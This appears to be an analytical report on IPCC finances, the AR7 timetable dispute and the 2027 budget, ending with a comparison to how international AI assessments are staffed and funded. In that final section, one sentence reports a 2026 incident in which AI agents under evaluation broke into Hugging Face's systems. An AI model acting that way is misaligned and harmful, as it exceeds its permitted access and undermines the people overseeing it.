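The IPCC also risked losing a smaller source of income that spring. In May 2017 Patricia Espinosa, the executive secretary of the UN climate convention, gave governments in Bonn a draft budget for 2018 and 2019 that left out the convention's yearly payment to the IPCC. The secretariat suggested that countries make voluntary payments directly to the IPCC instead, according to Climate Home News' *Climate negotiators rally to protect IPCC science funding*. The draft budget also assumed that the United States would keep paying its share of the convention's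 own costs.

The convention paid the IPCC CHF 243,245 in 2016, which was under 6 per cent of the IPCC's contributions but 10 per cent of contributions excluding those from the United States. The payment was steadier than most of the fund's income because the convention charges its members compulsory fees. Under the secretariat's proposal, a government that had supported the IPCC through those fees could have stopped doing so without anyone noticing.

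Governments that rarely agree at climate talks together opposed ending the UNFCCC's contribution to the IPCC. Jade Chiang reported in *Concerns over proposed elimination of UNFCCC contribution to IPCC* that Ecuador, speaking for the main group of developing countries, worried that the move would send the wrong message at a time of political uncertainty. Mali, speaking for the African countries, called the payment "a core priority budget item". A German diplomat told Climate Home News that ending it would be a very bad signal. The convention's spokesman, Nicholas Nuttall, described the response as great interest in the budget and declined to call it a pushback.

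At the session, governments agreed on a convention budget of EUR 56.9 million for the two years (UNFCCC, 2017). The approved budget includes a grant of EUR 244,755 a year to the IPCC (UNFCCC budget table). The grant is less than 1 per cent of the convention's budget, so the secretariat would have saved very little by ending it.

### The Montreal session

The Panel met in Montreal from 6 to 10 September 2017. By then the fund had CHF 1.9 million in hand for the year and promises of another CHF 1.8 million. Sokona warned delegates that the IPCC might have to stop some of its activities.

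Several donors announced increases during the session, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded:

- The European Union planned a grant of EUR 1.7 million by the end of 2017 and EUR 4 million over the following three years.
- The Netherlands would double its contribution to EUR 100,000, a step it had first announced in June in response to the American cut.
- Canada would double its yearly CAD 150,000 until 2022.
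- Norway expected to more than double its usual payment in 2018.
- The United Kingdom and Japan said that they intended to give more, without naming a sum.

Delegates also looked for savings and other sources of money. Poland proposed skipping Panel sessions that AR6 did not need, and Germany, Sweden and Switzerland suggested meeting remotely and reviewing the budget for efficiency. One government thought ministers could find the money in national security budgets, since storms were hitting the Caribbean and the United States that week. Another asked why the IPCC gave its reports away instead of selling them.

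The Financial Task Team agreed on an order of priority in case the money did not arrive. Its co-chair, Helen Plume of New Zealand, asked for the order to be included in the official record of the session (IPCC, 2018). The Secretariat came first, then lead author meetings, Panel sessions, Bureau meetings, expert meetings and workshops, and finally everything else, with communication first among the remaining items.

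The order puts the Secretariat above everything else, presumably because nobody else could book the authors' travel. It protects the people who write the reports ahead of the governments that commission them. Workshops and publicity, which a host or a foundation could more easily pay for, would have been cut first.

At the end of the session, the Panel adopted a budget of CHF 8.2 million for 2018, noting "with grave concern" that the money received and pledged would not cover it. The Panel put the remaining gap for 2017 at CHF 1.8 million. The Netherlands and Germany had asked for a timetable that would allow a fallback plan if the fund did not recover. The IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, preferred to wait a year to see how income developed, but some governments thought this was too long.

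### Macron's pledge in Bonn

At the yearly UN climate conference in Bonn in November 2017, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that Europe should cover the American share of the IPCC's budget and that from 2018 the IPCC would "not be short a single euro", according to The Citizen's *France, Europe come to aid of UN climate panel*.

A month later, at the first One Planet Summit, a climate meeting in Paris, France pledged EUR 1 million a year until the IPCC finished AR6, then due in 2022, according to the One Planet Summit. This was nearly CHF 1.2 million, about 60 per cent of what the United States had been paying and more than thirteen times the CHF 87,273 that France had given in 2016. France's pledge was not enough to meet Macron's guarantee alone, but with the larger grants that the European Union had announced in Montreal, it would more than replace the American money.

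The IPCC's leaders also used the Bonn conference to ask others for money. WMO and UNEP held a lunch for ministers at which several promised money, and the IPCC's chair and Secretary met senior representatives of 21 countries, including non-donors such as India and Brazil. In January 2018 the chair wrote to the UN Secretary-General as part of an effort to get support from the UN's regular budget. The IPCC noted that he had received no reply by early March.

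### What donors paid in 2017

The fundraising report of February 2018 lists every payment for 2017. The fund received CHF 5.13 million in cash, according to the IPCC, and about CHF 3.1 million of it arrived after the Montreal session. The table shows the largest changes from what the same donors gave for 2016.

| Donor | Recorded for 2016, CHF | Received in 2017, CHF |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 137,222 | 753,807 |
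| Norway | 57,887 | 687,490 |
| Sweden | 80,000 | 393,493 |
| United Kingdom | 138,961 | 293,636 |
| Switzerland | 100,000 | 265,000 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 163,034 |
| Denmark | 0 | 156,688 |
| Ireland | 0 | 116,588 |
| Belgium | 240,000 | 80,000 |
| Australia | 157,476 | 14,597 |
| United States | 1,964,000 | 0 |

The Swiss figure excludes another CHF 200,000 that Switzerland paid early for 2018. The comparison is approximate for other donors too, because some payments were for a different year. For example, the IPCC thanked Canada for increasing its contribution, but both payments Canada made in 2017 were for 2016.

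Norway, the European Union and Sweden together gave about CHF 1.56 million more than the year before, which replaced four-fifths of the American contribution. The number of governments paying rose from 21 to 32, but the four that had never paid before (Ireland, Israel, Monaco and Morocco) gave only CHF 233,000 between them.

Pledges can also be slow to arrive. In Montreal, the European Union spoke of paying EUR 1.7 million by the end of the year, but less than half of that had reached the fund by then.

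These sums were enough to prevent the crisis that the IPCC had projected for the end of 2017. If the fund spent three-quarters of its budget that year, it would have had about CHF 4.7 million left in December.

### The true increase in 2018

The CHF 13.8 million recorded for 2018 was three times the 2017 total, but CHF 6.5 million of it was multi-year pledges, mainly from France and Denmark, that arrived later.

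The next table lists that money under the years in which it arrived. Denmark paid CHF 616,824 in December 2019, according to the IPCC's list of that year's payments (2020).

| CHF million | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions as recorded | 4.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| Pledges paid after 2018 | – | – | −6.5 | – |
| French instalment | – | – | – | +1.2 |
| Danish instalment | – | – | – | +0.6 |
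| Adjusted total | 4.4 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| of which United States | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| of which all other donors | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Contributions therefore rose by about two-thirds between 2016 and 2018 and held steady in 2019. The IPCC's list of cash contributions for 2019 totals CHF 7.7 million, slightly above the adjusted figure. This includes an unusual CHF 800,000 from Switzerland for a single Panel session, held in Geneva three years later.

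The same correction applies to 2020 through 2022. If Denmark owed the rest of the CHF 6.5 million, it still had about CHF 1.2 million to pay. Together with the French instalments, this would make the recorded totals too low by around CHF 1.6 million a year.

The most important row is the bottom one, which shows that donors other than the United States almost tripled their payments in two years. The IPCC had been asking for larger contributions since April 2016, with modest results. Finance ministries seem to have responded more to a sudden, public loss than to a gradual decline. But governments also had another reason to pay, because the special report on 1.5°C, which they had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement, was due in 2018.

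### How much each source of recovery was worth

Larger contributions from other donors, the return of American money and lower travel spending during the pandemic all helped the fund to recover.

The United States resumed payments in 2018 with CHF 0.39 million, while Donald Trump was still president. By 2024 it was giving CHF 1.4 million a year, according to the IPCC's contributions table (2025). That is less than it gave in 2016, and some of the later money was for Working Group III's office in Malaysia. The United States paid CHF 7.0 million from 2018 to 2024. At its old rate it would have paid CHF 15.7 million from 2017 to 2024, so the cut cost the fund CHF 8.7 million.

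Other donors gave CHF 45.0 million from 2018 to 2024, or CHF 6.4 million a year. From 2017 to 2024, they gave about CHF 30 million more than they would have at the 2016 rate. Because 2016 was a poor year, a longer baseline is fairer. Compared with the same donors' average of CHF 3.2 million a year from 2005 to 2016, the increase was about CHF 24 million. On either measure, the increase was more than twice the American shortfall.

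The pandemic's effect on the fund can only be estimated. In May 2017 the IPCC had budgeted CHF 9.7 million for meetings of authors, experts and governing bodies in 2020 and 2021 together. It usually spends half to two-thirds of its meeting budget, so in-person meetings would have cost CHF 4.8 million to CHF 6.5 million. The fund did not save all of this, because the Panel met in Paris in February 2020, with help from UNESCO (IPCC, 2020), and online sessions still needed interpreters. The pandemic also lengthened the assessment cycle, which added to spending on the Secretariat, for which the IPCC had budgeted CHF 1.9 million a year.

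| Source of recovery | Years | CHF million |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors, above their 2005–2016 average | 2017–2024 | 24 |
| United States, payments after it resumed | 2018–2024 | 7 |
| Less travel and fewer in-person meetings | 2020–2021 | 4 to 6, before the cost of a longer cycle |

By the end of 2019, before the pandemic, other donors had given about CHF 11 million more than they would have at the 2016 rate, and the United States had paid CHF 0.7 million. The fund therefore got through its most dangerous period almost entirely on money from other donors. American payments and savings from flights cancelled during the pandemic later helped to rebuild the reserve.

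Host governments provided a smaller saving. In March 2018 the Secretariat cut CHF 592,000 from that year's budget, mostly because hosts had agreed to pay for meeting costs, according to the IPCC. The reduction for the Panel's session in Paris was CHF 280,000, the standard charge for four days. The Secretariat also booked flights earlier and held most meetings of the IPCC's Executive Committee online. These measures moved some of the cost to other budgets, but they did not reduce the scientific work. The Secretariat also added CHF 330,000 to the 2018 and 2019 budgets for publishing and translating reports.

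### Whether AR6 suffered

The IPCC produced every report it had planned for AR6. The table compares the dates governments expected in September 2017 with what happened. The dates for the main volumes come from Future Earth's *Report on IPCC Plenary and the Sixth Assessment Cycle* (2017), and those for the earlier reports come from Climate Home News' *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap left by Trump*.

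| Report | Expected in September 2017 | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Special report on 1.5°C | September 2018 | October 2018 |
| Methodology report on inventories | 2019 | May 2019 |
| Special report on land | 2019 | August 2019 |
| Special report on oceans and ice | 2019 | September 2019 |
| Working Group I | April 2021 | August 2021 |
| Working Group II | July 2021 | February 2022 |
| Working Group III | October 2021 | April 2022 |
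| Synthesis report | First half of 2022 | March 2023 |

The first four reports are the best test of whether the shortage did any damage, because their authors wrote them during the worst of it and finished before the pandemic. The report on 1.5°C came out a month after the date given in the press, but in the month the Panel had set aside to approve it. The other three came out in the year expected.

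The four later reports were finished between four months and about a year behind schedule. The pandemic is a much better explanation for the delays than a shortage of money. It forced Working Group I to extend a review and cancel a meeting in Chile. At the time, contributions were well above their 2016 level and travel costs had fallen.

The shortage made planning harder. In Montreal, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, co-chair of Working Group I, told governments that she could not tell how much money would be available to bring authors to their meetings in the coming years. She wanted to know before the IPCC invited scientists to volunteer. The IPCC called for nominations five days after the session ended, when more than half of the year's money had not yet arrived.

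## The shortfall since 2024 and the blocked budget for 2027

Since 2024 the IPCC has faced both a shortage of money and governments' refusal to release funds, either of which can stop an assessment. In 2025 its Trust Fund took in little more than half of what it spent. In the autumn of 2026 governments nearly failed to approve a budget for 2027, although the IPCC still had cash in Geneva.

### Contributions fall below spending

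The IPCC received CHF 3.8 million in contributions in 2025 and spent CHF 6.9 million, according to its preliminary figures. The cash balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million as a result. Spending had also exceeded contributions in 2024. In Lima in October 2025, the Panel noted "with concern" that the decline in contributions was accelerating.

Contributions began to fall before the United States stopped paying. Most of the drop from 2023 to 2024 came from the European Union, whose entry in the IPCC's table of contributions fell from CHF 3.1 million to CHF 0.04 million. American payments rose between those two years.

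Accounting probably explains much of the European drop, because the fund can record a multi-year grant all at once and the EU has a history of promising money in blocks. The EU gave CHF 7.5 million from 2018 to 2024, about two-fifths of it in the 2023 entry. If that entry was a multi-year grant, the EU signed an agreement in 2023 and had no new one to sign in 2024. Its seven-year average of CHF 1.1 million is a better guide to its support than the entry for 2023 or 2024.

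The 2025 deficit is harder to attribute to the timing of donors' payments. If donors had still been paying off large pledges from earlier years, the cash balance would have fallen by less than the gap between new contributions and spending, but it fell by the full amount. The Secretariat may have counted some old instalments as 2025 income, but even then the fund received only about CHF 3.8 million.

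Donors other than the United States gave an average of CHF 6.4 million a year from 2018 to 2024, so the 2025 total was about 40 per cent below their usual level. In 2017 the same group almost doubled its payments within months of the American cut. The size of the reserve may be one reason for the difference. The fund had CHF 5.8 million in January 2017 and three times as much in January 2025, so a finance ministry could reasonably conclude that the IPCC was in no immediate danger.

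### The United States stops paying and leaves

The United States gave CHF 1.4 million in 2024 and then stopped. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave the IPCC. A newsletter, *The IPCC's turbulent life after Trump*, described "a Trump-sized hole in its budget". Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) also linked the pressure on the budget to the American withdrawal.

The drop in American funding accounts for less than half of the 2025 shortfall. If the United States had paid CHF 1.4 million again that year, the fund would still have spent CHF 1.7 million more than it received.

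The withdrawal may matter more in later years. After the 2017 cut, the United States kept its seat and was paying again by 2018. A future administration that wanted to contribute again would probably want to rejoin first, which is a bigger political step than restoring a budget line.

### How long the reserve would last

A week before the Panel met in Bangkok in March 2026, the Secretariat published projections for 2026 to 2029 that combined three levels of contributions with three levels of spending. It also set aside CHF 5 million of the cash balance as a "wind-down" reserve, the estimated cost of closing the organisation in an orderly way. The fund is therefore in trouble once its balance drops below CHF 5 million.

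The table gives the results in CHF million. The figures for matching contributions are yearly averages.

| Spending level | Total spending, 2026–2029 | If contributions match spending | If contributions are just enough to finish AR7 | If contributions stay at 3.8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 32.9 | 8.2 a year; balance stays at 14.7 | 5.8 a year; balance falls to 5.0 by end of 2029 | Below 5.0 in second half of 2027; nothing left by end of 2028 |
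| Significant cuts | 26.2 | 6.6 a year; balance stays at 14.7 | 4.1 a year; balance falls to 5.0 by end of 2029 | Below 5.0 by end of 2028; 3.7 left at end of 2029 |
| Severe cuts | 17.4 | 4.4 a year; balance stays at 14.7 | 1.9 a year; balance falls to 5.0 by end of 2029 | Never below 5.0; falls to 10.2 in 2026 and recovers to 12.5 by end of 2029 |

If contributions stay at their 2025 level and nothing is cut, the money runs out in the year when the three working groups might be seeking approval for their reports. In the middle column, the fund has only its wind-down reserve left in 2029 and could not start an eighth assessment cycle.

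If the IPCC made significant cuts, donors would need to give CHF 4.1 million a year, 8 per cent more than in 2025, for it to finish AR7 with its wind-down reserve intact. Under business as usual, they would need to give 52 per cent more than in 2025.

The next table lists what each set of cuts would remove. Most of them would begin in 2027.

| | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Online, except Panel sessions, one Bureau session a year, the fourth author meeting for each main and methodology report, and two meetings for the synthesis report | All online |
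| Editing and translation of AR7 | Summaries for policymakers and glossaries only | None |
| Printing | Much reduced | None |
| Inventory software and emission factor database | Half the 2026 amount | No money |
| Travel to outreach events | Down by 50 to 70 per cent | None |
| Media training | Halved | None |
| Support for each co-chair who asks | CHF 25,000 a year | None |
| Vacant Secretariat post | Frozen until 2029 | Frozen until 2029 |

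Even business as usual leaves out the Data Distribution Centre, and all three levels assume that WMO does not raise its charges.

Severe cuts would reduce spending from CHF 8.3 million in 2026 to CHF 3.1 million in 2027 and CHF 3.0 million in each of the next two years. The Secretariat alone had a budget of CHF 2.9 million for 2026, so the fund would pay for almost nothing beyond the Secretariat's office in Geneva. Present contributions would more than cover this spending, which is why the balance recovers in the bottom row.

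The IPCC could therefore probably finish AR7 on the money it receives now by working roughly as it did during the pandemic. This would mainly hurt the countries the fund exists to help, because the IPCC would lose the in-person meetings that bring in authors and delegates from poorer countries and would publish reports that many officials could not read in their own language.

The Secretariat's dates may also be too early. If the fund spent the same share of its budget as in 2024 and 2025, it would use about CHF 7.2 million in 2026 instead of CHF 8.8 million. If spending in later years were lower by the same proportion and contributions stayed at CHF 3.8 million, the balance would drop below CHF 5 million during 2028, about a year later than the Secretariat projected, and about CHF 3 million would remain at the end of 2029. The Secretariat's 2017 projections were too pessimistic.

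Income in the first half of 2026 was close to the previous year's pace. By June, 19 per cent of the budget had arrived, according to PINA. That is about CHF 2.1 million, or more than half of the 2025 total. The percentage looks alarming mainly because the budget was much larger than donors' recent contributions.

### How governments can block spending

The Secretariat can spend from the Trust Fund only under a budget that the Panel has approved by consensus. A few governments, or in principle one, can therefore hold up a year's spending, whether or not they contribute. Saudi Arabia, which has given almost nothing, has as much power over the budget as Norway.

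If contributions and spending in 2026 matched the Secretariat's projection, the fund would end the year with about CHF 9.7 million, slightly more than the budget governments eventually approved for 2027. But Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, wrote that the Secretariat cannot spend money it already holds unless governments have agreed on a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session quotes Lambert's post, which lists everyday Secretariat work, in-person author meetings and Panel sessions among the things that would have stopped without one.

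Much of the assessment would have continued, because employers, host governments and UN bodies pay for it outside the fund. Authors could have kept drafting at home, but those from poorer countries would have had no money to travel to meetings, and the Panel could not easily have met to approve the drafts.

The Panel usually settles the next year's budget at its second session of the year, in the autumn, partly so that WMO's finance department can supply the figures. If governments fail to agree then, they have only about ten weeks before the current budget expires.

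In February 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told the Executive Committee that there was precedent for running on an "indicative", or provisional, budget, according to the IPCC (2026). The Secretary at the time, Abdalah Mokssit, confirmed that the IPCC had done so in this cycle and the last one, but pointed out that those cases were unrelated to an agreement on a schedule. By 2026 governments could not agree because of the schedule.

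### The dispute over AR7's dates

The Paris Agreement requires countries to review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The next one ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Many governments want all three working group reports by then, but others want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come out in 2029.

The IPCC has known about this problem since 2017, when the Panel discussed how to fit its cycles of about seven years to a five-year stocktake. Bomzan describes the options it considered:

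- shortening the cycle to five years
- lengthening it to ten, with an update halfway through
- keeping seven years and writing special reports for each stocktake

A task group studied the question, reached deadlock and recommended none of them.

By the end of the Addis Ababa session in October 2026, governments had narrowed seven proposed timetables for AR7 to four:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Reports finished before COP33 |
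|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

The co-chairs of the working groups had proposed option 1. Option 3 came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India.

Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want the new reports to inform the 2028 stocktake (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*), as AR6 informed the first in 2023. Without them, governments would judge their progress on adaptation and emissions using assessments from 2022. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a few countries were delaying science their region needed to save lives, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)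 on the Addis Ababa session.

*FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026) notes that the scientists leading the reports also advise delivery in 2028, and that governments routinely followed such advice in earlier cycles. A paper by Skea identified risks of a longer schedule, including losing authors and relying on literature that is out of date by the time a report appears.

**The case for 2029.** India said it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC has a wider purpose than serving one climate negotiation. Saudi Arabia objected to closely spaced approval sessions, overlapping reviews, and extra work for governments already busy with the UN climate talks. It wanted Working Group I's report in May 2028 and the other two working groups' reports in 2029. Russia asked for enough time for authors to finish and for experts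 and governments to review, and thought the risk of losing authors would be "minimal".

Kenya wanted any timetable to ensure that developing countries are adequately represented. It told reporters at the COP31 climate summit in November that the debate was about capacity, not politics, according to *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics* (Matiashe, 2026).

The complaint about speed has some basis. The Bureau chose most AR6 authors in January 2018, and governments at the time expected the three reports 39, 42 and 45 months later. Bomzan dates the selection of AR7's authors to August 2025, so the 2028 dates in option 1 would give them 33, 35 and 37 months, or six to eight months less. Option 3's later dates would keep roughly to the AR6 pace, giving Working Groups II and III about two months more than the AR6 plan did.

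The stocktake's technical phase, when experts and officials review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Supporters of finishing in 2028 have already lost part of what they wanted, because none of the four remaining options has more than Working Group I's report finished by then. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three reports between February and April 2028, but that proposal is not among the four. The remaining choice is whether ministers will have the other two reports at COP33.

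The capacity argument is more convincing for Kenya than for developing countries as a whole. The least developed countries have some of the smallest administrations and fewest scientists, yet as a group they support the 2028 timetable. Both camps have argued that their timetable is better for inclusion. Saudi Arabia has an obvious economic interest in slowing the report on cutting emissions, which is a reason to examine its claims carefully. But overlapping reviews would still strain small ministries, and a government that cannot staff three reviews in a few months has a real problem whatever its allies' motives.

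### How the dates became tied to the budget

A yearly budget for an assessment is also a rough timetable, because it sets how many author meetings, reviews and approval sessions the IPCC will pay for that year. No budget could therefore be completely neutral between governments that wanted the reports approved in 2028 and those that wanted 2029. The Secretariat's forecast for 2027 was based on approval in 2028, so a government that wanted 2029 could see approving such a budget as accepting the earlier dates. Leaving the meetings out would delay the drafts and make approval of the reports in 2028 impossible.

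Governments avoided the problem in Lima in October 2025. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that they failed to agree on dates but allowed work to continue in 2026 under the approved budget.

The provisional agenda for the March 2026 session in Bangkok did not mention the timetable. Algeria, China, Egypt, India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Venezuela and others objected, and the Panel added it on the first day. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* cites the Bulletin's account of Saudi Arabia's warning that putting the question off to the next session "risked a scenario in which the budget would not be approved".

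*UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) cited diplomats who said the Saudi and Indian request for 2029 had nearly derailed the session. Friction over the dates spread to other subjects, including the IPCC's rules and its progress reports, according to IISD's *Amid financial pressures IPCC unable to find common ground on AR7 timeline*. The Panel made no formal decision on the dates, but EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reported that governments clearly wanted to settle them at the next session.

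That session opened in Addis Ababa on 12 October. Skea had warned in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026. He set up a contact group on the second day, but it did not work beyond its allotted hours until the day before the session was due to end. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening. Governments had failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on AR7's timetable, and had not agreed on a budget for 2027 or later years. Carbon Brief reported that this left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis".

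The Secretariat was changing leaders at the same time. Mokssit was about to retire when the Panel met in Bangkok, Ko Barrett was interim Secretary in Addis Ababa, and by early November Annett Möhner was writing to governments as Secretary.

### The partial budget for 2027

The Panel met again online from 1 to 3 December 2026 and finished early on 4 December. El Folio's *El IPCC aprueba fondos para 2027 y deja su informe sin fecha* (2026) reports that governments approved about CHF 9.4 million for 2027 and a revised 2026 budget of about CHF 11.3 million. *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, an AFP report in La Nación, gives about CHF 10 million for 2027, probably the same sum rounded.

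The approved money covers the Secretariat, preparations for future sessions and some of the work on the reports, including meetings where authors can compare their progress. It does not cover some of the author and working group meetings the IPCC had planned, or preparations for the synthesis report. The Panel would have to approve these separately.

The total is about CHF 3.1 million, or a quarter, below the Secretariat's forecast of CHF 12.46 million. At the standard rates, that difference would pay for about five Working Group II author meetings. Some of it may have come from items other than meetings, since the Panel had also trimmed editing and data services in 2025.

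The IPCC said in its press release of 4 December, quoted by Carbon Brief, that the agreement would let it "continue its work on all planned products for the seventh assessment cycle". Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, told Le Figaro that this was "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. The release is accurate in the narrow sense that authors can keep working on every report, but the budget does not pay for every step needed to finish them.

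In the release, Skea praised the "constructive tone" of the talks, but Carbon Brief reported that he called the budget a "severe compromise" that avoided a financial "precipice".

Accounts of who conceded also differ in emphasis. A French diplomatic source told AFP that the countries opposed to the 2028 dates had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. The source said they dropped it after countries from five continents opposed them and China changed its position. Basu had listed China among the countries resisting the 2028 dates, so China may have changed its position only on the budget. The final budget is still partial, and the opponents of the 2028 dates kept at least some of what they wanted. France supports the 2028 dates, which may be why its diplomat described the result as a retreat.

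Governments again put off the decision on dates, this time until their March 2027 meeting in Singapore, which falls after the deadline Skea had given for a 2028 timetable. Several options for 2028 are still formally open, but each month without a decision makes them harder to meet. Because governments decide by consensus, one that prefers later dates can make them more likely by withholding agreement, even if it does not persuade the others.

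Gerrit Hansen, a commenter on Carbon Brief's forum, had heard that the agreement lets work go ahead until the Singapore session but defers other important milestones, and one of the site's journalists had heard the same. If so, governments will again negotiate the dates and the missing money together.

A later finish would also cost more. AR6's synthesis report came out 11 months after the last working group report. With the same gap, the AR7 synthesis report would come out in June 2030 under option 3, six months after the Secretariat's projections end. Running the Secretariat for those six months would cost about CHF 1.4 million, not counting meetings.

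### African delegates in the online session

More than 30 African countries wrote to the Secretariat before the December session. They warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable places to take part from. About 450 people registered for the session, according to El Folio, but Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries could participate.

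That is one delegate's count, and the reasons for each absence may differ. If it is close to correct, most African governments had no part in a decision that the IPCC presents as a consensus of its members. Any delegates who were unable to connect had no chance to object. The missing countries probably included some on each side of the dispute over dates, since dozens of African, European and Pacific countries support 2028 while Kenya and others do not.

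Meeting online saved the fund the cost of flying in delegates, which is CHF 480,000 for a Panel session in the standard budget. The Secretariat's severe cuts would move every session online from 2027, including those where governments approve the summaries line by line. Its significant cuts would keep Panel sessions in person. The Panel session in Singapore is due to be held in person.

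## How international AI assessments are staffed and funded

Since 2023 governments have set up two international assessments of AI, and both publish much faster than the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and its secretariat is inside the British government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a UN body of 40 experts, called the UN panel below to distinguish it from the IPCC's Panel of governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired the safety report from the start and now also co-chairs the UN panel.

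### The International AI Safety Report

The report came out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it and published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. A second full report, by Clare, Prunkl and Andriushchenko (2026) among others, followed in February 2026. The interim version appeared about six months after the summit, the first full report 14 months after the summit, and the second full report 13 months after the first. The team also publishes shorter "key updates" between reports and released the second in November 2025.

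The UK provides the staff who support the work. The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) credits a government secretariat at the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and one person from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. In early 2025 the UK government (2025) said it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home. The UK's role resembles that of a government hosting an IPCC technical support unit, except that the British staff serve the whole assessment rather than one volume. The cost to the UK is unclear.

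The writers are a small group of researchers. Stephen Clare, listed as independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French public research institute, were the lead writers in 2026, and Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany was one of the chapter leads. The writers' employers may pay for some of their time, as IPCC authors' employers do, but Clare has no listed employer. It is also unclear whether the UK or anyone else pays the writers.

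Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The UN, the European Union, the OECD and the 30 countries invited to the 2023 summit nominate its members. Members advise the chair on the content and promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025. Some nominees hold government posts, such as Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and others work at universities, such as Brazil's nominee, a professor at the University of São Paulo. Australia had not yet named anyone.

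The 2026 report lists 29 countries with nominees, including China and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. Its wording does not rule out that other countries also had nominees.

These nominees have far less power than IPCC delegates. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the advisory panel's role as "technical feedback only". A nominee can argue for a change, but the chair can publish without every government's agreement. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) says that the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. This exception could keep some evidence or discussion secret, but it does not give governments the right to rewrite the findings.

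### How the UN panel was set up

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, at the UN in September 2024. The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. Military uses of AI are outside the mandate.

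The resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer and bars UN employees. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and commit to attending meetings, drafting and reviewing.

Anyone could apply to join the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, whereas IPCC authors need a nomination from a government or observer organisation. More than 2,600 people applied and 40 were chosen, about 1.5 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of nominees for AR7's main reports. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), a small office under the Secretary-General. Secretary-General António Guterres sent the 40 names to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026. The members' terms began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General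 Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* notes. Its delegate said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments, and objected to how the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. Two of the 40 members are nevertheless American, and China and Germany have two each.

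### What the UN panel has published

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day in-person meeting in Madrid in April. The report has 386 references, a few of them listed twice, and 58 pages, compared with more than 2,000 in each volume of AR6.

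The preliminary report covers a wider range of subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including jobs, health, education, human rights and the environment. It also cites the safety report for several of its points on governance. The UN panel's website has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on a breach that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version", released in time for world leaders' yearly gathering in New York. The IPCC has no procedure for responding to an event within weeks.

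The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). It is meant to inform the May 2027 meeting in New York of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN gathering of governments and other organisations.

Governments do not formally approve the text. Under the resolution, the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The Assembly held one such briefing on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before publication (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report states that members had full discretion over its content. It presents the findings as a broad consensus that members need not endorse in every detail, so the 40 scientists could finish the report without negotiating each line.

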